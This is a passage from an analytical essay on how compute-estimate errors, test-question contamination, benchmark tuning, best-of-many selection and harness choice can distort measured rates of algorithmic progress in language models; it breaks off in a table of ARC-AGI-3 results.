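Scher's method selects for low recorded compute, so a model with an understated compute figure is especially likely to be on the line. An inflated score can also put a small model on the line by lifting it over the threshold. Errors in the other direction tend to remove a model from the line, so the errors don't cancel out the way they might in an average of all models.

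Selection for low compute also gets stronger along the line. The first model only has to reach the threshold before any other, however much compute it used, but each later model has to reach it with less compute than any earlier one. The line therefore starts with a model that was not selected for low compute and ends with the one that used the least compute among many candidates, which makes the slope too steep.

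Compute estimates are uncertain enough for this to matter. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database that Scher used, there should be a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies within a factor of 3 for estimates marked "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative".

Suppose five equally efficient models all have "Likely" compute estimates, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. On average, the lowest of the five estimates will be about 5 times too low. Suppose also that these models came out a year after an equally efficient model whose compute was known exactly. A line from the earlier model to the one with the lowest estimate would then show progress of about 5× a year, even though efficiency had not changed. With "Confident" estimates, the false rate would be about 2× a year.

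Scher's main results use both "Confident" and "Likely" estimates, but his rates fell only slightly when he kept just the "Confident" ones. This suggests that noise in the less certain estimates explains only a little of his fast trend. However, a few wrong compute figures had raised his result more than threefold before he corrected them.

A model at the end of a line may also be there for good reasons. Shah said he had no idea what was going on with EXAONE 4.0 (1.2B), the very small model on Scher's 25-point line. According to LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025), pretraining used 12 trillion tokens and 8.65 × 10^22 FLOP. A standard estimate for such models, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, gives almost exactly the same FLOP figure. A large error in the pretraining count is therefore unlikely, although the count leaves out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning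 that followed.

The model's scores are strong in some areas and ordinary in others. In LG AI Research's comparison, it scored 45.2 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against 36.8 per cent for Alibaba's somewhat larger Qwen 3 1.7B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, it was slightly behind, with 71.5 per cent against 73.9. Its AIME score fell to 22.3 per cent when the developers cut its reasoning allowance from 64,000 tokens to 1,000. The model may simply be efficient, and long answers clearly account for some of its mathematics score, so none of this is evidence of score inflation.

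The Rosetta Stone data involve a milder form of selection. When a model had several results on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. The highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, so this choice would raise the measured rate if newer models had more results per benchmark than older ones. But the researchers left out systems built for a particular benchmark, such as the many software agents made for SWE-bench Verified.

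### When the compute count is wrong

An error in compute affects the rate differently from an error in the score. Suppose the recorded compute is F/u, so that u is the factor by which it understates the true figure. Then

measured b = C − k log(F/u) = b + k log u.

If u changes from u₀ to u₁ over a year, the measured rate is

exp(Δb/k) × u₁/u₀.

This bias does not depend on k. If the count includes all the compute of older models but only half the compute of models released a year later, the measured rate is twice the true rate. At k = 0.168, this has the same effect as score inflation growing by 0.12 units. Missing the same share of every model's compute does not change the rate.

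Post-training could cause such an error, because Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from its main training figure. If post-training compute grew from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of pretraining compute within a year, leaving it out would roughly double the measured rate for that year. Scher believes that post-training still uses less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models in his data. If so, the omission would raise his rates by no more than about 10 per cent over a year.

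When a developer publishes too little about a model's size, data or hardware, Epoch AI may estimate its compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. An inflated score then leads to an inflated compute estimate, and the two errors tend to cancel. But the method also hides real efficiency gains, because it attributes the higher scores to more compute. Epoch AI therefore labels these estimates and advises researchers to exclude them when studying how scores depend on compute.

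Researchers need to know whether a suspected distortion has grown with release date, by how much each year, and whether it alters the score or the compute count. For example, Ho and colleagues found a gap of 0.12 units between benchmarks with and without published developer results. The gap was not statistically significant, and their average does not show whether it was growing. If it were real inflation, affected every benchmark and had built up evenly over two years, the measured rate would be about 1.4 times too high. Inflation that had been constant throughout would not affect the rate.

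Leaked questions and benchmark tuning change the score, so the yearly growth in their effect has to be converted into units of capability and divided by k. Leaving out a teacher model's compute makes the compute count too low. The resulting bias is u₁/u₀, the yearly change in the factor by which compute is understated, and it doesn't depend on k. Reasoning training can cause both kinds of bias, because it raises scores through longer answers and uses post-training compute that many counts omit.

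## Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or equivalent ones, in a model's training data. Researchers have shown that it is common and can raise scores. It distorts the measured rate of progress only if it raises newer models' scores more than older models' scores, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Copies and equivalents

An exact copy contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. A partial copy contains only part of the test item, such as the question without its answer. A model that learns to solve a semantic duplicate can also solve the test question, even if the two share no sentences.

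One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) identifies a function that does the same job in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI, its developer, makes public. The comments in the training example describe the task in different words, and the code works differently. MBPP's solution keeps a stack of items still to unpack, while the function in the training example calls itself on each inner list. A filter that looks for matching text would miss the pair.

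The paper's definition of a semantic duplicate is broad. It includes harder training tasks that contain the test task, and tasks that supply the insight needed to solve it. Flattening a list is also a standard exercise that most programmers learn early, so it is debatable whether having seen it counts as a leak. The MBPP score is accurate as a measure of whether a model knows the standard exercises, but inflated as evidence that the model can write functions unlike any it has seen.

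### Why contamination might grow with time

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that test questions get into training data. Benchmark authors often publish their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers collect training text. Many questions come from material that was already public, such as Wikipedia. And when someone tests a model through its developer's servers, the developer may store the questions and train later models on them. Copies and worked solutions accumulate after a benchmark's release, so later models are more likely to be trained on them.

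In an informal test on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. Ten problems is a small sample, but the contrast is hard to explain by chance.

Training datasets have also grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, according to Spiesberger and colleagues. A larger dataset probably contains more copies of a given question, though the copies don't necessarily make up a larger share of it. Some developers now use language models to rewrite existing text as extra training data, which can produce many semantic duplicates even if nobody intends to copy a test.

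Other changes reduce contamination. Developers filter out text that matches known benchmarks. Some benchmark authors keep their questions private, add new ones regularly, or mark their files with a unique string so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that regularly replacing the questions makes it harder to compare scores over time, and measuring progress depends on that comparison.

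Contamination also depends on a benchmark's age. GPT-4 came out before many of the tests in Scher's index existed, whereas the models of late 2025 could have trained on copies. This probably affects the Rosetta Stone scale less, because a strong new model's capability estimate depends mostly on hard tests, which tend to be newer and have had less time to leak. But semantic duplicates can be older than the benchmark. Programmers were posting code to flatten lists long before MBPP, so older models will have trained on it too.

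Outsiders can rarely check which effect is larger. Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, using results from before September 2024, and found enough information to judge how much the training data overlapped with the test data for only nine. Four of the nine models had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis or described their filtering.

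### A search through Olmo 3's data

Olmo 3's training data are public, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search them directly for duplicates of test questions. They used a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A separate model converted each training passage and test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. For each question, the researchers then ranked the training passages by their similarity to it.

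Two tasks can be very similar without being equivalent. For MBPP and CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the researchers therefore asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether passages from the most similar 0.1 per cent were semantic duplicates of the test questions. They checked up to 100 passages per question in each of five training datasets. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

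The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. When they labelled 190 pairs by hand, they found that the judge had missed 30 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

False matches could instead inflate the figures. If a judge checks 100 passages per question and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of non-duplicates, it will find at least one "duplicate" for 63 per cent of questions that have none. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The CodeForces figure is therefore less certain than it looks. The MBPP result is much more reliable, because about 40 per cent of the passages in the most similar 0.1 per cent were duplicates.

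The search also found exact copies in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which contained at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during that stage of training, and the researchers think the copies probably caused the rise. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. The score rose only 4.5 points even though half the test was in the training data, so the number of leaked questions is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

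Standard filters remove very few semantic duplicates. The researchers rebuilt the filters that several developers have described and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had found. The table shows the share of pairs each filter removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Matching run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
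| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Developers designed most of these filters to find matching text, so a developer can filter carefully, report that the data are clean and still train on equivalents of most of a test's questions.

### Training on half of a test

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. A model that only memorises answers should improve only on the half it has seen, while one that also learns how to handle that kind of question should improve on the unseen half too. They added a related benchmark as a control to see whether any improvement extended beyond the original benchmark.

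The clearest results came from MuSR's murder mysteries, in which the model chooses between two suspects. Each story is generated from a tree of clues, so the researchers could make semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree or by changing branches that don't affect the answer. Olmo 3 solved 66 per cent of the mysteries before fine-tuning and 86 to 88 per cent afterwards, with almost no difference between the seen and unseen halves. Exact copies had about the same effect as semantic duplicates. Scores on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, stayed at about 28 per cent.

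The researchers call such gains shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on new questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The model had never seen duplicates of the unseen half, so it had learned something about MuSR mysteries in general. The training examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Better worked solutions produced larger gains, so some of the 20 points may come from copying a good method.

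Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised the score by 17 points on the seen half and 2 points on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised the score by 9 points on the seen half and 7 on the unseen half. They also raised the score on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, from 55 to 67 per cent, so the improvement carried over to another benchmark. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered the score by more than 8 points.

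These experiments used far more duplicates than training data normally contains. For a more realistic test, the researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test problem. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned a second copy of each on the same set with 500 examples replaced by duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries. On the unseen mysteries, the contaminated copies scored higher than the uncontaminated ones by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

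The contamination was only partly realistic. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so they duplicated each mystery at the natural rate for a problem in MBPP, where duplicates are unusually common. Together the duplicates made up 5 per cent of the training set, a lot for one type of puzzle. Training also made ten passes through the data. For Olmo 3, there was no gap between the contaminated and clean copies on unseen mysteries after five passes, and part of the final gap arose because the clean copy's score fell from 57 to 51 per cent.

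The controls are also weak. Olmo 3's score on TrueDetective is close to the 24 per cent expected from guessing, so a small improvement in detective reasoning might not show up. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that training on duplicates of some questions can raise scores on others in the same benchmark, but much weaker evidence that the improvement is limited to that benchmark. It is also unclear how well results from brief fine-tuning of small models apply to the pretraining of very large ones.

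### New questions for an old test

When the training data are secret, researchers can write new questions that closely resemble an old test and see whether a model does worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Its new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people were paid to write without help from language models.

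The comparison is valid only if the two sets are equally difficult. The researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new problems may have been slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, did about equally well on both.

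In tests between April and July 2024, some later models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, the worst by about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed this gap at almost every size. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k questions, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation is probably only part of the explanation.

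The strongest models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without remembering the answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone.

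Even the affected models could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems, but most of its apparent efficiency on this test was real. It still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) extended the idea to tests that differ in difficulty. It uses a group of reference models to estimate what score on the original test usually goes with a given score on a new one. In the paper's example, a model gets 60 per cent on the new test, which for the reference models corresponds to 37 per cent on the original. If the model gets 72 per cent on the original, the estimated inflation is 35 points. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately contaminated with half of a benchmark, and its estimates agreed closely with the true effect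 (r² = 0.94).

ConStat then tested well-known models with new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo. It estimated inflation of about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8k, 7 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions), and 3 points for the chat version of Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag (a common-sense test). Most combinations of model and benchmark showed no significant effect. But ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so it finds none if a whole generation of models, including the reference models, has the same inflation.

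Neither method needs access to training data, but both need new questions, which are expensive. The 448 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, cost over $120,000. Rewriting old questions is cheaper, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that it does little to prevent the effects of contamination. They deliberately contaminated ten models and tested 20 ways of altering the questions, including paraphrasing, translating and adding wrong answer choices. No method resisted contamination significantly better than the unaltered questions on all five benchmarks.

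Models can also score lower on a new test for reasons unrelated to leaked questions. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Phi-2 did 36 points better on GSM8k than its score on another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, would predict. They suspect this was mainly because MathQA required an immediate multiple-choice answer, with no room for working. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave recent models the same 80 programming problems in ordinary and deliberately obscure languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and at most 11 per cent in any of the obscure languages. The models struggled because the languages were unfamiliar, whether or not they had seen the problems before.

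GSM1k avoids this difficulty by imitating GSM8k as closely as possible, but this means that a model that had learned to handle this style of problem from semantic duplicates would do better on both sets, just as Olmo 3 improved on both halves of MuSR. The gap between a model's scores on the two sets measures what the model gained from particular leaked questions, but misses most of any gain that extends to the whole type of problem. The strongest models' small gaps therefore don't rule out contamination by semantic duplicates.

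### Memory and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a public software project, and hidden tests check the result. The original fixes and much of the discussion around them are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents evidence of contamination, which raises scores, and of faulty tests, which lower them.

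To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct change and the line numbers where it belonged. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this exposure had raised their scores.

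OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for features that the description did not ask for. The flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without having seen them in training, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so faulty tests could explain much of the recent slowdown on this benchmark.

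The two problems interact, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that is unfair to models that don't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning referred to an option from the release notes of a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this option, but the task description did not mention it. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to the score. Memory could also have helped on ordinary tasks, which this estimate does not include.

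OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit found that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken too. By then the best models had reached 80.3 per cent. Only about 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, so at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Faulty tests can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and a high score on a broken task is not by itself evidence of contamination.

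### From leaked questions to a rate of progress

None of these studies measures how score inflation changes with release date or training compute. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that rising scores on reasoning benchmarks partly reflect growing contamination, but they did not compare models from different years. The GSM1k results hint that contamination increased for some models, but they do not give a yearly rate. Models from before GSM8k had no gap between their GSM8k and GSM1k scores, and by 2024 the gap ranged from nothing for the strongest models to about 8 points for the most affected.

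The relation between contamination and compute is just as uncertain. Mistral's largest model had no gap, while its smaller ones did. If that pattern were general, the Rosetta Stone method would overestimate progress. But the significant effects that Dekoninck and colleagues found for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were in the 70-billion-parameter versions. Ho and colleagues took their estimate of the return to compute from Meta's models, so they could just as easily have underestimated progress.

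Trend lines fitted to the cheapest models may be more vulnerable to contamination, because some of the models with clear gaps on GSM1k, such as Phi-2, were small and scored well for their size. However, averaging scores over ten tests would dilute a gap on any one test.

Shah thought that leaked questions were probably a minor factor in Scher's results, and the evidence on exact copies supports him. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8 per cent of them with their answers. They estimate that this inflates scores by about 4 points, but that figure depends on an assumed conversion factor. A simpler calculation gives an upper limit by assuming that gpt-oss-20b had memorised the answers to 13.8 per cent of the test, and that those questions were of average difficulty. Without the memorised answers,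 it would then have scored about 83 per cent instead of 85. That removes about 2 points from the 41-point gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, and less than a tenth of the gap in log-odds.

Semantic duplicates are harder to dismiss because they are far more common than exact copies, filters miss most of them and tests such as GSM1k are poorly suited to finding their effects. Suppose that over two years inflation in the newest models' scores grew by 3 percentage points on every benchmark, that their scores were near 50 per cent and that each benchmark had a slope of 1. With the Rosetta Stone's average return to compute, the estimated yearly rate of progress would be about 1.4 times too high, so a measured 6× would really be about 4×. At 10 points, close to the effect on MuSR, the rate would be 3.3 times too high and the true figure less than 2×. There is no evidence that inflation has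 grown by 10 points on every benchmark, and this is unlikely because many benchmarks have few duplicates. A bias of a few tens of per cent is much more plausible, although this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Researchers could measure the bias from contamination by giving old and new models both an original test and a fresh version, then plotting the gap between each model's two scores against its release date. They would have to include models from before the original test, as GSM1k did with GPT-2. To detect gains from semantic duplicates of test questions, they would also need a second benchmark that tests the same skill in a different format and is easy enough for the older models to score well above chance.

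## Training and tuning for the benchmark

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without using any of the benchmark's questions. For example, it can train the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of a benchmark's type of task in this way, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it misconduct, and compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. But a model trained this way will outscore an equally capable model that wasn't. If developers adopt the practice between two dates, the higher scores will look like a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

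Developers train and tune models for benchmarks in several ways. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data (requests paired with good responses) into pretraining. Stability AI reworded part of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on which gave the best benchmark results.

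A more recent example is *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), which uses 1,535 training tasks set in a computer's command-line terminal. The researchers checked for contamination by looking for copies and close paraphrases between these tasks and 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. Training on such tasks could raise a Terminal-Bench score even if none of them overlapped with the test. In practice, contamination and benchmark tuning are hard to separate, because a large collection of practice tasks will probably include semantic duplicates of some test questions.

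Benchmark tuning also includes choices made after training. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish the one with the highest score, or improve the software that runs the model during the test. Either choice can raise the published score even if the model has learned nothing new.

### Old and new models with the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which had been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. The models have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. By the training dates in the paper, 34 are from before November 2023 and 22 are from that month or later. The researchers chose this cut-off because technical reports began to mention practices like those above in late 2023. They estimated each model's pretraining compute F from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, then fitted this equation to scores on MMLU and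 GSM8k:

A = m × max(0, log F − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, c is the log compute at which scores start to rise above guessing, and m is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute.

That advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8k. The median training dates of the two groups are only about seven months apart, so at face value progress was very fast.

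The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8k, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards the gap between newer and older models was 0.5 points on each benchmark, not significantly different from zero. The older models had improved a great deal, some of them from chance level, and the newer ones only a little. Scores still rose steadily with compute, so fine-tuning had not simply made all the models alike. A single curve, fitted to old and new models, explained 99 per cent of the variation on MMLU and 96 per cent on GSM8k.

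The researchers also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning some of the older models on the task data. The fine-tuned versions scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8k, slightly more than the newer models' advantage. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups further, which reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

On MMLU, the researchers nearly eliminated newer models' advantage without any fine-tuning by changing the test format. In the usual format, the model sees four lettered options and picks a letter. In a "cloze" test, the model sees only the question, and the researcher checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, newer models' advantage was only 0.8 points and not statistically significant. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, and newer models had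 no significant advantage on either. When the researchers rewrote both as lettered multiple-choice tests, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised them should do better in either format.

The match between old and new models is less exact than the figure of 0.5 points suggests. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that causes other than task training contributed −0.4 points to the newer models' advantage on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8k (standard error 3.2). The 95 per cent interval for GSM8k therefore extends about 6 points in either direction, so up to a third of the original 19-point advantage could have come from those other causes.

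Fine-tuning could also have hidden a real advantage of the newer models by damaging them. It lowered the scores of several, including Llama 3 8B and the Qwen 2 models, until the researchers reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step). As a check, they used the best of five learning rates for each newer model on MMLU. The gap moved from 0.5 points in favour of the older models to 0.5 points in favour of the newer ones, so damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain the MMLU result. They did not report the same check for GSM8k.

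### What the newer models had gained

How much of the newer models' advantage was real depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, they had mostly become better at choosing among lettered options. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so that part of the score is inflation. On GSM8k, a model that solves 19 more problems in every hundred is better at school mathematics. Older models could catch up with a little extra training, but the newer models already had the skill.

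If better data counts as algorithmic progress, as it usually does, so does a way of adding a useful skill with little compute. Preparing models for tasks that people care about could account for much of the progress that Beren Millidge attributes to data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he admits he presents no detailed evidence.

Even so, gains from practice are a poor basis for a yearly rate of progress. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, a 23-fold reduction. The examples contain roughly 20 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the 300 billion used to train Pythia 6.9B, one of the older models. A developer can't get the same reduction again the next year by adding more of the same practice, because models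 already trained on such examples gain little from more of them.

A trend line is therefore steeper if it covers the period when developers adopted the practice. This can happen again each time an index adds a new kind of task, such as the agentic tests in Scher's data.

The release date is also only a rough guide to how much a model was trained for the benchmark. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the same 56 models by language, those trained on both English and Chinese outperformed those trained mainly on English at equal compute, by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8k. Once all the models were given the same preparation, both gaps shrank to about one point. Several of the bilingual models were from before November 2023. The differences between developers were about as large as those between newer and older models, so a measured rate of progress can depend on whose models are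 in the data.

On the other hand, the shared curve may hide some real progress. Many newer models were trained on more text than is optimal for their training compute, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. This should have lowered their scores relative to older models at equal compute, so something else must have improved for them to keep up. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and used a similar amount of training compute, but has about a ninth as many parameters. A measure based only on training compute shows almost no progress between the two, although the newer model is much cheaper to run.

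### Harder tests and later models

The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks, reusing their fine-tuned models. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, with their absolute size in the last column.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage | Gap after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
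| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The gaps that remain on MMLU-Pro and MATH are statistically significant. They could reflect real progress, or practice questions that were not similar enough to the test. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The GPQA results are weak evidence either way, because the best and worst models were only about 10 points apart. The evidence that the gap disappears completely is therefore strong only for MMLU and GSM8k.

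The result extends beyond base models. Among 36 models fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU before equal preparation and by 0.1 points afterwards.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), members of the same group, studied 61 somewhat newer models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 from 2024. To prepare them equally, they fine-tuned every model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, then compared the resulting rankings. Without this fine-tuning, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76 per cent of the time (an average rank correlation of 0.52). With it, they agreed about 88 per cent of the time (a correlation of 0.76). Unequal preparation therefore explains much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the study mainly compares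 rankings rather than old and new models, so it doesn't give a corrected rate of progress.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of old and new models with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Doing so would take a lot of compute. Fine-tuning the original 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, and even the most compute-intensive of them was trained with only about a fifth as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Researchers would also need the models' weights and suitable practice data. In an earlier version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues noted that it would be difficult to correct for training on a developer's proprietary task data.

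The results don't necessarily apply to Scher's models. By 2025, most developers were probably preparing their models for multiple-choice questions, so the models may have differed little in that preparation. They may instead have differed in how much they were prepared for coding and agentic tasks.

### Publishing the best of many versions

If a developer tests several equally good versions of a model, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest score will usually be above their true level. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above that level, the highest of ten is 1.54 above, and the highest of 27 is about 2.0 above.

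In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena let some developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

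Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, submitted to test how much private testing could help, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, submitted for the same purpose, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena's *Our response* says that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was statistical noise. It also says that any developer could submit as many private versions as Arena had capacity for. The point about noise is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

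The benefit can be estimated roughly from the margins of error, which were about 20 points either way and so imply a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high on average. On Arena's scale, a model rated 20 points above its opponent is expected to win about 53 per cent of votes. The researchers' simulation suggests larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

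Private testing can also help a developer choose a version that people really prefer. Arena's operators defended it on these grounds in a statement reported by The Decoder. The 38-point difference between the two Aya-Vision-32B versions may be partly real, and releasing the better one benefits users. Its published score would still tend to be too high, because luck partly determines which version scores highest.

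Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the model isn't public within two weeks. These rules make sure the score belongs to a model people can use, but they don't correct for the luck in choosing it.

The same calculation applies to any benchmark that a developer can run privately. On an index that averages ten tests of 500 questions each, chance variation in the score of a model that gets about 50 per cent has a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would score up to 1.1 points too high on average. With a slope of 1 and the Rosetta Stone's average return to compute, this would overstate progress by a factor of up to about 1.3 in the year that developers began selecting in this way. The effect is much larger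 on a small test such as AIME 2025, which has 30 questions and on which the best of ten single attempts could average up to 14 points too high.

Selection can't keep adding this much every year, because its benefit grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from one version to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, but going from ten to 100 adds less than one more standard deviation. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain a fast trend that lasts for several years.

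### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. It passes the questions to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. Results from September 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much the harness can affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons.

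| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
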